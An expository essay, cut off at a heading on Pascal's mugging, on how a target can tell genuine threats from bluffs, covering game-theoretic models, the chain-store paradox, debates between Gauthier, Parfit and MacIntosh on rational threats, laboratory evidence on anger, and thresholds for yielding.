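# Telling genuine threats from bluffs

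## What a threat is and what its target needs to know

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless that person complies with a demand, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. Unions threaten strikes, states threaten war and kidnappers threaten to harm hostages. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, treat these as versions of one problem. Because the threatener would lose by carrying out her threat, she has a reason to drop it once the target refuses, and a target who knows this has a reason to refuse. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) calls this the "built-in implausibility" of threats. Yet some threateners do carry out their threats, and bluffers have a reason to imitate them. The question is whether a rational target can tell the two apart.

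### Threats, warnings and offers

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something one "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose. One of his examples is a person who threatens to blow up everyone in the room, herself included, unless somebody closes the window.

In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher Gauthier (1994) treats a threat as a conditional intention to retaliate that meets two conditions. The target must expect to lose more from the retaliation than he would gain by ignoring the threat, and the threatener must also lose by retaliating. Gauthier imagines a lane that serves two farms. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop helping with repairs because he expects his neighbour, who needs the lane, to mend it alone. She answers that if he stops, she will let it go to ruin. Her answer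 is a threat because she would much rather mend the lane alone than lose it.

Without that reluctance, the same words would be a warning. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls "I shall do X unless you do Y" a warning if X would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if X would be worse for both of us. In Schelling's example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is normally a warning, and telling him that you will shoot is a threat. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, instead defines a warning as informing the hearer about the situation he is already in ("if you cross, the bridge will break"), and a threat as an attempt to change that situation. Schiller leaves some cases open, such as a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot". Parfit's test is more useful to a target who wonders what will happen if he refuses, because the harm to the speaker is his reason to doubt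 that she will act. She can therefore try to pass off a bluff as a warning by pretending that acting would not harm her.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on what it is compared with. Kiener's *Coercion* discusses a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that the right comparison is the one the slave would prefer. Gauthier points out that promises and threats also differ in practice, because a promise that works must then be kept, whereas a threatener faces the burden of carrying out a threat only if it fails.

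People can make threats without saying "unless". Schiller describes a friend who is outvoted on which film to see and says maybe she'll just go home. If the others object, she can say she left the oven on. But having that excuse also weakens her threat, because the others can see how easily she could back out.

### Genuine threats, credible threats and bluffs

A threat is genuine if the threatener would in fact carry it out after a refusal, and a bluff if she would not. Her sincerity when she speaks does not settle the matter. Someone who means every word and then loses her nerve was bluffing, as far as the target is concerned, and someone who planned to bluff but lashes out when refused was not. (Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent can sincerely intend to carry out a costly threat at all.)

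A threat is credible when the target's evidence gives him good reason to believe it, which can be true even of a bluff. In a remark that Schiller quotes, Richard Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. The plan required him only to appear willing. A genuine threat can also fail to be credible. Schelling observes that a threat can be so large that the target thinks it "too awful to be real" and ignores it, even if the threatener would carry it out. Political scientists often use the word in another sense. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare calls a threat "credible" if it would be rational to execute, which is closer to what "genuine" means here.

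A bluffer may lack the means to carry out a threat, like a robber with an empty gun, or the will, like a robber with a loaded gun who would never fire it. James Fearon's article *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) makes the same distinction for states, which have private information about their capabilities and their resolve and an incentive to misrepresent both. The target needs different evidence for each kind of bluff, because checking whether the gun is loaded would expose the first robber but would not show whether the second is willing to shoot.

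### A running example

Suppose a threatener demands d = 10 from a target, in thousands of dollars, say, and threatens a harm that would cost him h = 100. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener c, which varies from one threatener to another. If the target refuses and she backs down, she loses k = 2, perhaps in reputation.

The threatener moves first and either keeps quiet or makes a threat. If she makes one, the target yields or refuses. If he refuses, she either carries out the threat or backs down.

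| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps quiet | 0 | 0 |
| She threatens, he yields | −10 | +10 |
| She threatens, he refuses, she carries it out | −100 | −c |
| She threatens, he refuses, she backs down | 0 | −2 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. If the target refuses, a threatener with c = 1 loses 1 by going ahead and 2 by backing down, so she goes ahead, and her threat is genuine. A threatener with c = 20 would lose 20 by going ahead, so she backs down, and her threat is a bluff, unless something has bound her in advance.

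Bluffing is possible only when the target cannot see c. If he could see it, he would pay 10 to avoid losing 100 when c = 1, and refuse when c = 20. She could foresee the refusal, so she would not make the threat. Zagare gets the same results from two games with the same order of moves, in which the challenger ranks the outcomes as these two threateners do. The challenger makes the demand and gets her way if it is rational for her to carry out the threat, and otherwise leaves things as they are.

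The c = 1 threatener is making a threat, not just giving a warning, even though she prefers to go ahead after a refusal. The harm itself still leaves her worse off by 1, and she prefers to inflict it only because of k, which she took on by making the threat. Schelling noticed that the line between threats and warnings is fine, because if a person commits herself before she speaks, her message is in effect a warning about incentives she has already changed.

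### How a threat comes to be genuine

In the simplest case, just described, a threatener who is refused prefers going ahead to backing down, so c is smaller than k. The reason is often reputation. According to Schelling, a country that threatens to resist a small local attack may gain little from the fight itself but much from being believed the next time it makes a threat.

A threatener with c = 20 can also bind herself. She might drive too fast to stop, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. She could also put up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down, but it must be more than 18 to make her threat genuine. With a forfeit of 10, she would lose 12 by backing down instead of 2, which is still less than 20, so she would still be bluffing. Schelling uses his own payoff tables to make the general point that a commitment backed by too small a penalty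 doesn't change behaviour.

Finally, she may be disposed to carry out her threats whatever the consequences. Parfit calls such a person a threat-fulfiller and imagines one on a desert island with a bomb, who forces the only other inhabitant to work for her by threatening to blow them both up. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India that describes a similar practice among the Bhats and Charans, revered bards who escorted treasure through dangerous country. If robbers approached, a bard threatened to wound and then kill himself, and the robbers generally gave way because they feared bearing the guilt for his death. The bards did carry out the threat when they had to, because the standing of their caste depended on it.

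Anger can lead people to punish others even when they lose money by it. In the February 2025 draft of *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith model a game over 20 dollars. The first player can share the money, keeping 7 and leaving 13, or grab 17 and leave 3. If she grabs, the second player can accept the 3 or destroy everything. His frustration is the gap between what he expected and the most he can still get. He values his own money minus θ × frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how much he wants to vent his anger. If he expected 13, his frustration is 10, so accepting is worth 3 − 170θ to him. Destroying everything is worth 0, so he does it whenever θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected the grab, he feels no frustration and accepts, however large θ is.

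If the second player threatens beforehand and knows that the first player believes him, he comes to expect the 13. A grab would then make him angry enough to punish, so making the threat has made it genuine. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' laboratory test, threats changed what players expected and raised the rate of costly punishment. A target who knew exactly what the threatener was like before the threat might therefore still be wrong about what he will do after it.

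### What the target would have to know

To be sure of his ground, the target in the running example would need to know six things.

1. Whether she has the means, and whether the harm is as large as she says. If it were really 8, nobody would pay 10 to avoid it.
2. What carrying it out would cost her. Strictly, he needs what she believes c to be, since she will act on her belief. Schelling points out that a threatener may even pretend to be mistaken about her own costs, so that she seems likely to blunder ahead.
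3. What backing down would cost her. Much of k may lie with third parties. A union that bargains at many plants has more to lose by giving way at one of them than a management with a single plant.
4. Whether she has bound herself, and whether she can undo it. After a refusal the threat has lost its purpose and both sides would like to be rid of the commitment.
5. What she believes about him. If she expects him to yield with probability q, threatening is worth 12q − 2 to the bluffer with c = 20, who gains only if q is above 1/6. The c = 1 threatener gains if q is above 1/11. A target whom threateners expect to yield one time in eight would hear from the genuine kind alone, whereas one with a name for giving in would hear from both.
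6. Whether yielding would really avert the harm.

Studies of threats long neglected this last item. Pauly (2025) reports in *The Art of Coercion* that 18 to 31 percent of US threats have succeeded, depending on how one counts. He argues that this record is poor for so powerful a country partly because targets expect punishment whether or not they comply. A state may face several demands backed by the same sanctions, or several adversaries of whom only one is satisfied. A concession may also reveal things that invite further threats. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, likewise argues that coercion needs a credible assurance of restraint as well as a credible threat. In the running example, suppose the target knows the threat is genuine but thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the harm will follow even if he pays. Yielding then costs him 105 on average,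 and refusing costs 100. What Pauly calls the assurance dilemma makes this problem worse, because the steps that convince a target that the threatener will strike if he refuses also make it harder to believe that she will hold back if he yields.

The threatener compares c with k and the target compares d with h, so it would not help the target to compare her pain with his own. Schelling rejects the common idea that a believable threat must hurt the target more than the threatener, and so does Slantchev (2014) in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. For example, a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat works if the old car's owner believes it.

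### Types, priors, updating and equilibrium

The target cannot see most of these facts, so game theorists describe what he can reasonably believe about them. They call the private facts that decide whether the threat is genuine the threatener's "type". The simplest version of the example has two types, one with c = 1 and one with c = 20, and neither is bound in advance to carry out the threat.

The target's prior is the probability he gives each type before he has any evidence about this threatener. If he thinks that 20 out of every 100 people who might threaten him have c = 1, his prior for the genuine type is 0.2.

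Bayesian updating is the rule for revising that number, p, the target's current probability that the threat is genuine. Suppose that all 100 would threaten him, and that 90 percent of genuine threateners but only 30 percent of bluffers name an exact date. Then 18 of the 20 genuine threateners and 24 of the 80 bluffers would name a date. If this one has named a date, p rises from 0.2 to 18/42, or about 0.43. If both types named dates equally often, p would stay at 0.2.

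An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. Suppose everyone knows that every threatener has c = 20. It is then an equilibrium for threateners to keep quiet and for the target to plan to refuse if one speaks. If the target planned to yield instead, a threatener would gain 10 by speaking, but the target would then do better to refuse, so those plans are not an equilibrium. When types are hidden, the standard concept is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires each party to choose sensibly at every turn given their beliefs, and to update those beliefs by Bayes's rule wherever it applies.

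In a separating equilibrium, the types behave differently, so the target can tell them apart. If only the c = 1 type made threats, for example, receiving one would raise p to 1. In a pooling equilibrium, both types behave alike, so if both would make the same threat, receiving it leaves p at 0.2.

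## Whether a rational agent can threaten sincerely

The simplest way to tell genuine threats from bluffs would be to show that a rational agent can only bluff. In the running example, a rational threatener with c = 20 backs down unless she has bound herself. A target who knows that she is rational, that c = 20 and that she has not bound herself can therefore refuse without risk. Nothing she says should change his mind, because talking does not change her costs.

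This argument covers only threats that would be worse for the threatener to carry out than to drop, but these include some of the gravest threats in history. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes an influential position in the nuclear strategy of the 1950s. Its supporters granted that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and hence irrational, but thought that threatening one could be rational. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, calls deterrence "a parent of paradox".

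### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), by the economist Reinhard Selten, presents a game in which the prospect of facing other targets later fails to give a threatener a reason to carry out her threat, even though they will hear of it if she backs down. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and everyone sees what has happened before. If a rival enters, the chain store either puts up with him or starts a price war.

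| What happens in a town | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| He stays out | 1 | 5 |
| He enters, the chain store puts up with it | 2 | 2 |
| He enters, the chain store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

Backward induction starts in town 20. The chain store has no later rivals to deter, so it accepts entry and earns 2 rather than starting a price war and earning 0. The last rival foresees this and enters. In town 19, a price war could pay only by deterring the last rival, who will enter regardless. The chain store therefore accepts entry there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. All 20 rivals enter, and the chain store earns 40.

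Selten's game implies that reputation cannot supply the threatener's k = 2 in the running example if later targets are certain of her costs and rationality and everyone knows which target is last. Later targets would learn nothing from seeing her back down, so backing down would not hurt her reputation.

Yet few people would expect a real chain store to behave like this. If it fought in the first eleven towns and that kept the other nine rivals out, it would earn 45. Selten called the mismatch a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought that explaining how people really behave would require a theory of limited rationality.

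Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, asks what rival 8 should think after the chain store has fought seven price wars. According to the induction, none of them should have happened. Rival 8 can still trust the proof and enter, or he can stay out because of what he has seen. If he and the next eight rivals stay out, the chain store earns 45 from their towns alone, which is more than the 40 it would get by never fighting, so the seven price wars were sensible. Trockel obtains this result as an equilibrium by having the chain store secretly decide its response in each town before the rival chooses. A rival who expects a fight stays out, so the chain store loses nothing by planning to fight. Trockel admits that this is no more plausible than before if there is only one town, but thinks it becomes more plausible as the number of towns grows.

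Other economists restored deterrence by giving the rivals a slight doubt about the chain store's payoffs or options. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argues that people have such doubts even about sensible opponents. Suppose you can take a fixed sum or let an anonymous stranger decide whether you both get nothing or you get a million dollars and he gets one dollar. A rational stranger would take the dollar. Rosenthal told people that the stranger was very sensible and asked what fixed sum they would value equally with relying on him. They always named less than a million. The target of a threat has a similar reason for caution if refusing would lose him 100 when the threat is genuine and save him only 10 when it is a bluff.

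### Gauthier's defence of deterrent threats

Backward induction assumes that a rational agent judges each action only by what will follow from it. Gauthier spent years arguing against this assumption, and MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a case that makes his position tempting. You head a superpower whose enemy may launch a nuclear attack, and you want as little harm as possible to everyone. You would prefer no attack, but if one came, you would rather not retaliate. The enemy can see your character, so a bluff would fail, and you will meet only once, so reputation doesn't matter. A sincere intention to retaliate would make an attack much less likely. But retaliation would only add to the harm, and a rational person cannot sincerely intend to do something she believes would be irrational. Because you want to minimize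 harm, you therefore cannot form the intention that would help prevent it.

Kavka's "toxin puzzle", which Gauthier discusses at length, isolates the difficulty. A wealthy scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. By morning you will have no reason to drink, and if you can foresee that tonight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

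In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis described the nuclear version of the paradox, in which it may be right to form the conditional intention to retaliate but wrong to fulfil it. Anthony Kenny escaped the paradox by concluding that forming the intention is wrong, while Gauthier concluded in 1984 that fulfilling it is right. On Gauthier's theory, it is rational to form an intention if forming it gives you the best expected results, and rational to do whatever it was rational to intend.

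Suppose the target can detect insincerity and yields to sincere threats with probability q. For the threatener with c = 20, a sincere threat is worth 10q − 20(1 − q), or 30q − 20, which is positive when q is above 2/3. If q is 0.9, the threat is worth 7, so according to the 1984 theory she should make it. The theory also says that if he refuses, she should carry it out and lose 20, provided she still thinks her estimate of q was reasonable. A target who refused because he knew she was rational would therefore suffer the full harm.

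### Gauthier's retreat

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind. Under his new test, carrying out a commitment is rational if it leaves you better off than you would have been had you never made it. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a fortnight or less apart. The one who harvests first assures his neighbour that he will return her help, although he is about to retire to Florida and could break his word without suffering for it. Keeping his word means doing some work, but he still does better than if he had harvested alone, as he would have without the assurance, so it is rational to keep it. The toxin drinker passes the same test because she is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither.

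A failed threat does not pass this test. If the threatener with c = 20 carries out her threat, she ends at −20, whereas she would have had 0 if she had kept quiet, and she can still end at −2 by backing down. Gauthier argues that she learns something when the threat fails, even though she knew all along that it might. She believed that threatening was her best course, and now she knows that it was not. If she went ahead, she would be disregarding that knowledge. Because she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat.

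The same test rules out some useful assurances. Suppose helping each other is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Mutual help is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than never having made it, so he can sincerely promise only to help if his luck is good. His neighbour values that promise at 8 but gets 9 by working alone, so she turns him down.

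Gauthier softens the result in his final pages. A person who adopts a general policy of making and enforcing threats should compare her position under that policy with her position without it. Suppose the threatener with c = 20 threatens ten targets, nine pay, and she enforces the threat against the tenth. She ends with 90 − 20 = 70 instead of 0, so enforcing the threat passes the test. Gauthier's own example is a firm that retaliates against its competitors' price cuts, even when a single act of retaliation loses money after counting the effect on its reputation.

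He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would cost more to carry out than the whole policy could gain. If c were 500, ten payments of 10 would cover only a fifth of it. A rational agent cannot sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely the target is to refuse. Nuclear retaliation, the case the 1984 theory was meant to handle, looks like an obvious example.

Gauthier adds that a policy of making threats may benefit the threatener only against people who are less than fully rational, because a rational target might adopt a policy of resisting threats. He also accepts that an agent may be unable to make an apocalyptic threat even when making it would have saved the agent from disaster. He thinks no theory of rationality can avoid every such problem, because the course that looks best beforehand may not look best later.

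### Objections from Parfit and MacIntosh

Once Gauthier counts a policy's past gains, he faces Parfit's objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Parfit imagines that he is disposed to ignore threats, and that this disposition once saved his life. Now his companion on a desert island threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. If past benefits can justify acting on a disposition, he should refuse and die, which Parfit thinks makes no sense. The same objection applies to the threatener who has collected 90 from nine targets, because she keeps the 90 whether or not she spends 20 on punishing the tenth.

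Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Becoming a threat-fulfiller might be an excellent decision if it makes other people give in, but carrying out a threat to set off a bomb would still be irrational. He illustrates this with a case from Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. It is rational for the man to take a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats cannot move him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is also rational, because it results from an advantageous disposition, and Parfit finds this hard to believe.

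The target cares whether the bomb goes off, and Parfit's view is less reassuring about that than the short argument, because a threatener who was rational last week may have turned herself into someone who will detonate it. Gauthier had argued that she could not form the intention to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit replies that this belief may only make the intention harder to form, so that she has to use an indirect method such as hypnosis or drugs.

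MacIntosh doubts that either of Gauthier's theories improves on the ordinary one. Under the 1984 theory, you should have whatever disposition is most advantageous. A disposition to retaliate benefits you while the enemy is deciding whether to attack, but once he has attacked you would do better without it. The theory then implies that you should drop it, and the enemy can foresee this. The 1994 theory has the same problem with assurances. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the most advantageous intention to form is to leave for Florida without helping her. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem and attributes it to the agent's desires staying the same throughout. Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapsed in this way would not be deliberating in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks Gauthier has not described a way of deliberating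 that would prevent commitments from lapsing.

He also argues that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. You could arrange for someone to brainwash you into wanting revenge, which would make your threat sincere and so protect you. Under the theory, you should do this, because it benefits you, but you also should not, because you would end up with an intention that the theory rules out.

MacIntosh proposes that the agent change what she wants. If she comes to want retaliation for its own sake, carrying out the threat serves her new desires, and she has no reason to change them back. Suppose the threatener with c = 20 came to value punishing a refusal at 19. Carrying out the threat would leave her 1 worse off, while backing down would leave her 2 worse off, so her threat would be genuine and entirely rational. This solution works only for people who can change their desires when it would be useful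 to do so.

### Anger

Anger may make a threat sincere without any deliberate change of desires. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, model how frustration leads to aggression, and Dufwenberg and colleagues extend the model to threats. Their game of sharing or grabbing 20 dollars has two equilibria if the second mover is prone enough to anger. In one, the first mover grabs and the second mover accepts it. In the other, she shares because he would punish a grab by destroying everything. The model also has an equilibrium in which a threat leads to the second outcome and silence leads to the first.

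Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this on 294 participants at Virginia Tech. Each participant played 20 rounds in the same role, with a newly matched partner each round. Punishing cost the second mover between 1 and 5 dollars, depending on the version, and a successful grab always earned the first mover 10 dollars. In half of the 16 sessions, the second mover could send a free-form message of up to 140 characters. Half of the rounds used the basic game, called the deterrence game. In the other half, the first mover had to grab twice before the second mover could respond, and any message came between the two grabs. The researchers classified each message as a threat or not.

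| Deterrence games with messages | Threat | Other message |
|---|---|---|
| Times played | 401 | 349 |
| First mover shared | 66% | 46% |
| Grabs that the second mover punished | 43% | 18% |

If players cared only about their own money, nobody would punish and threats would have no effect. Yet second movers carried out 43 percent of the threats that first movers defied, and the other 57 percent were bluffs. Across both kinds of game, second movers punished 30 percent of grabs whether or not players could send messages.

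The gap between 43 and 18 percent could arise because making a threat leaves people angrier when someone defies them, or because people who would punish anyway are more likely to threaten. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap, since participants who said they were more willing to punish unfair offers also sent more threats. The link between threats and punishment remains when the researchers compare each person's own rounds, but someone who feels vindictive in a particular round might both threaten and punish in it.

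Support for the anger mechanism is mixed. Second movers who mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger when first movers grabbed. But accounting for the second mover's hopes of a share shrinks the estimated effect of threats on punishment by only about 15 percent, when it should remove the effect entirely if threats led to punishment only by raising those hopes. Accounting for the second mover's stated plan to punish does remove the effect, but that plan is nearly the same thing as the punishment. A dislike of going back on one's word, which would be part of k, could explain much of this behaviour.

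First movers seem to have overestimated the chance of punishment. In the deterrence games with messages of any kind, they put it at 60 percent on average, but second movers punished 28 percent of grabs. The two figures are not quite comparable, because second movers could punish only after a grab. First movers who expected punishment tended to share, so the second movers who seemed most likely to punish may never have had the chance. The second movers' own plans avoid this problem, because the researchers collected them all before the first mover chose. On average, second movers put their chance of punishing at 45 percent, still well below 60.

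In the version where the first mover ended up with 7 dollars after sharing and 17 after a successful grab, grabbing paid better on average because second movers punished 31 percent of grabs. Sharing would have paid better only if they had punished more than 59 percent.

### What "she is rational" tells the target

Rationality limits how a person pursues her goals but puts few limits on the goals themselves. An angry player who pays 3 dollars to punish a grab may be doing what she most prefers. A target who knows that the threatener is rational can't conclude that she will back down unless he also knows how she will view what she would lose by carrying out the threat after he refuses, and whether she has committed herself to carrying it out. If Gauthier's argument about policies is right, he must also know that she is not following a profitable policy of carrying out her threats.

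If he does know these things, he needs to know little else in a single encounter, not even whether she knows that he knows them. A long series requires far more knowledge. The last of Selten's rivals, rival 20, needs to know only that the chain store is rational and what its payoffs are. Rival 19 needs to know that the chain store knows that rival 20 knows this, since otherwise the store might fight in the hope of scaring rival 20. Each earlier rival needs two more layers of knowledge than the next, so rival 1 needs 39. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, which has infinitely many layers.

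The players' knowledge of each other's rationality would also have to survive evidence against it. Rosenthal describes a game in which a player moves only if his opponent has already departed from every equilibrium, and asks whether that player should still expect her to act in her own interest at her next move. The game theorist Robert Aumann defended backward induction on the basis of common knowledge of rationality, but Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Backward induction in games*, argues that the defence is mistaken.

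A milder version of this difficulty arises in a single encounter. Suppose the threatener with c = 20 is rational, and knows that the target knows this and knows her costs. She then expects him to refuse, so she makes no threat. A target who hears a threat therefore learns that at least one of his assumptions is false. She may be hoping he doesn't realize that she won't carry it out, in which case he can safely refuse. But she may also have lower costs than he thought, have committed herself in advance to carrying it out, or be angry enough to do so anyway.

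## How sure the target must be before yielding or refusing

A target who can't tell whether a threat is genuine still has to yield or refuse. The simplest way to compare the two is to assume that the threatener will carry out the threat after a refusal with a fixed probability p, and that nothing the target does now will affect who threatens him later.

### The yielding threshold

In the running example, the target loses 10 for certain if it yields. If it refuses, it loses 100 if the threat is genuine and nothing if it is a bluff, so its average loss is 100p, where p is the probability that the threat is genuine. The target should yield if 100p is more than 10, so if p is above 0.1. For any demand d and harm h, the threshold is d/h.

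A target who is 85 percent sure that the threatener is bluffing should therefore pay. With the prior of 0.2 used earlier, he would pay every time, and four out of five payments would go to bluffers. Ellsberg described the threatener's problem as making her threat "sufficiently plausible", and here any chance above one in ten is sufficient. The same calculation gives the most she can extract, which is 20 at p = 0.2. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion to bargaining over gains from trade, with the two sides haggling over what the target will pay to avoid the harm.

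Both d and h must measure how bad the outcomes are for the target, not just the money. If losing 100,000 dollars would make him lose his house, it may be far more than ten times as bad as losing 10,000, which would put his threshold below 0.1.

He needs to be surer than this if the harm may follow even after he yields. If r is the probability of that, yielding costs 10 + 100r, so he should yield only if p exceeds r by more than 0.1. If r is 0.05, p must be above 0.15, and if r is 0.9 or more, he should never yield. If only genuine threateners would inflict the harm, and half of them would do so even after he yielded, yielding would remove only half the risk and the threshold would double to 0.2.

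A matching condition applies to deterrence, where the target is a potential attacker threatened with retaliation. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, supposes that the attacker gains B if the attack goes unpunished and loses C if it meets retaliation. If the probability of retaliation is R, the expected gain from attacking is (1 − R)B − RC, which is positive only when R is below B/(B + C). This threshold is equivalent to d/h, where d is the B the attacker gives up by holding back and h is the B + C difference between an unpunished attack and one that meets retaliation.

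The threatener in Aambø's model is a coalition whose members vote on retaliation under a publicly known rule. If each of four members would independently vote to retaliate with probability 0.7, R is about 0.65 when three votes are enough and 0.24 when the vote must be unanimous. When B equals C, the threshold is 0.5, so only the three-vote rule deters the attacker. But unanimity makes retaliation after a false alarm less likely. Aambø calls the model deliberately simplified and grants that votes are highly unlikely to be independent in a real coalition, whose members share intelligence and influence each other.

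### What an imperfect test is worth

At p = 0.1, the target in the running example loses 10 on average whether he yields or refuses. Suppose he has a test that flags 80 percent of genuine threats and 20 percent of bluffs. Of 100 such threats, 10 are genuine and 90 are bluffs, so the test flags 8 genuine threats and 18 bluffs. A flagged threat has 8 chances in 26 of being genuine, about 0.31, so he should yield. An unflagged one has 2 chances in 74, about 0.03, so he should refuse. He loses 10 on each of the 26 flagged threats and 100 on each of the 2 genuine threats the test misses, for a total of 460, or 4.6 per threat. The test therefore reduces his average loss by 5.4, even though most of the threats it flags are bluffs. A perfect test would reduce his average loss to 1.

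The same test can be worth nothing to a target who starts with a different p.

| p before the test | p if flagged | p if not flagged | Average loss without the test | Average loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

At p = 0.01, the target should refuse even a flagged threat. At p = 0.5, he should yield even to an unflagged one, because its chance of being genuine is still 0.2, twice the threshold. If he yielded only to flagged threats at p = 0.5, his average loss would rise from 10 to 15. The test can improve his decision only if p is initially between about 0.03 and 0.31.

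If a test is equally accurate on genuine threats and bluffs, and p starts at 0.5, a threat that the test classifies as a bluff is genuine with a probability equal to the test's error rate. The test must therefore be right more than 90 percent of the time before it can change the target's decision, and human judges may well not be that accurate. A test that was right 95 percent of the time would cut his loss from 10 to 7.5.

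Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a test's value, however, because the two kinds of error lead to different losses. Refusing a genuine threat loses the target 90 more than yielding to it, while yielding to a bluff loses him only 10 more than refusing. Consider a test that flags 98 percent of genuine threats and half of all bluffs. At p = 0.5 it is right only 74 percent of the time, but it cuts his loss to 8.4, because he can safely refuse the threats it doesn't flag. All these figures assume that bluffers don't learn how the test works and change their behaviour.

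### Why base rates are hard to learn

A target also needs some idea of how common genuine threats are, which he can't get by yielding. If he pays and no harm follows, he can't tell whether the payment prevented it or the threatener was bluffing.

Suppose a target thinks that either 2 percent or 30 percent of the threats he receives are genuine, and gives each figure an even chance. His probability p that a threat is genuine is then 0.16, so he yields. After fifty payments p is still 0.16, because he can learn whether a threat was genuine only by refusing. The first refusal would lose him 16 on average, instead of the 10 he loses by yielding, and p would fall below 0.1 only after three refusals in a row without harm. If the true figure is 2 percent, knowing it would save him 8 on average on every later threat. But a target who expects only one or two more threats has no reason to accept the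 larger loss in order to learn this, so he may go on yielding to bluffers without making any mistake.

A target who judges a threat by what happened when other people refused can underestimate the danger, because people don't choose at random which threats to refuse. Imagine 50 threats that look serious, 35 of them genuine, and 50 that look feeble, 2 of them genuine. If everyone pays in the first group and refuses in the second, only 2 of the 50 refusals, or 4 percent, lead to harm, although 37 percent of all the threats and 70 percent of the serious-looking ones were genuine. Someone who received a serious-looking threat and relied on the 4 percent would refuse, and lose 70 on average instead of 10. Dufwenberg and colleagues avoided this problem in their laboratory by collecting players' plans in advance, which nobody can do with real extortionists.

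In international disputes, the bias can be in the opposite direction. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) begins with a disagreement about how often threats succeed. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the victim, and they judged that the defender's threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined most of these cases, accepted only 10 as real instances of deterrence, and found at most two successes. They rejected most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to fight. They blamed the failures on psychological biases that affect leaders in a crisis.

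Fearon explains the pattern without any such biases. A state that expects the defender to fight will start a crisis only if it wants the prize enough to risk war. The defender's threat is then believable but usually fails, because the challenger had already allowed for it. If the challenger expects no resistance, it may start a crisis hoping for an easy gain. The defender's threat may then be a bluff, but even a doubtful threat can make the challenger withdraw. More credible threats therefore fail more often across crises, although extra credibility would help in any single crisis. Lebow and Stein kept only the cases with believable threats, which were the ones most likely to end in failure.

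Fearon finds the same pattern within the crisis of July 1914. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought from the start that Russia was about as likely to fight as to back down. When Russia mobilized, German leaders believed that it would fight and went ahead anyway. They had thought British intervention less likely, and they doubted Britain's warnings right up to its declaration of war. Yet one of those warnings led Bethmann to cable Vienna twice urging restraint, though by then it was too late. In the dispute over Venezuela's debts in 1903, Germany expected no resistance from the United States. After Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, Germany accepted arbitration. It is far from clear that Roosevelt would have gone to war.

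These cases illustrate the argument better than they test it, and Lebow and Stein's ten are a small sample. Huth and Russett also objected that Lebow and Stein had judged leaders' intentions without fixed rules that were independent of the known outcomes. But if Fearon is right, genuine threats are overrepresented among those that states defy, so the proportion of defied threats that end in war exaggerates how many threats are genuine. In the extortion example, people defied the feeble threats, so the record understated the danger. A target has to know why others refused before it can use such a record.

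Not knowing the base rate may make people more willing to pay. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that when the odds are highly ambiguous, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. A target whose best estimate is a 0.08 chance that the threat is genuine may act as though the chance were 0.12, and pay.

### Pascal's mugging

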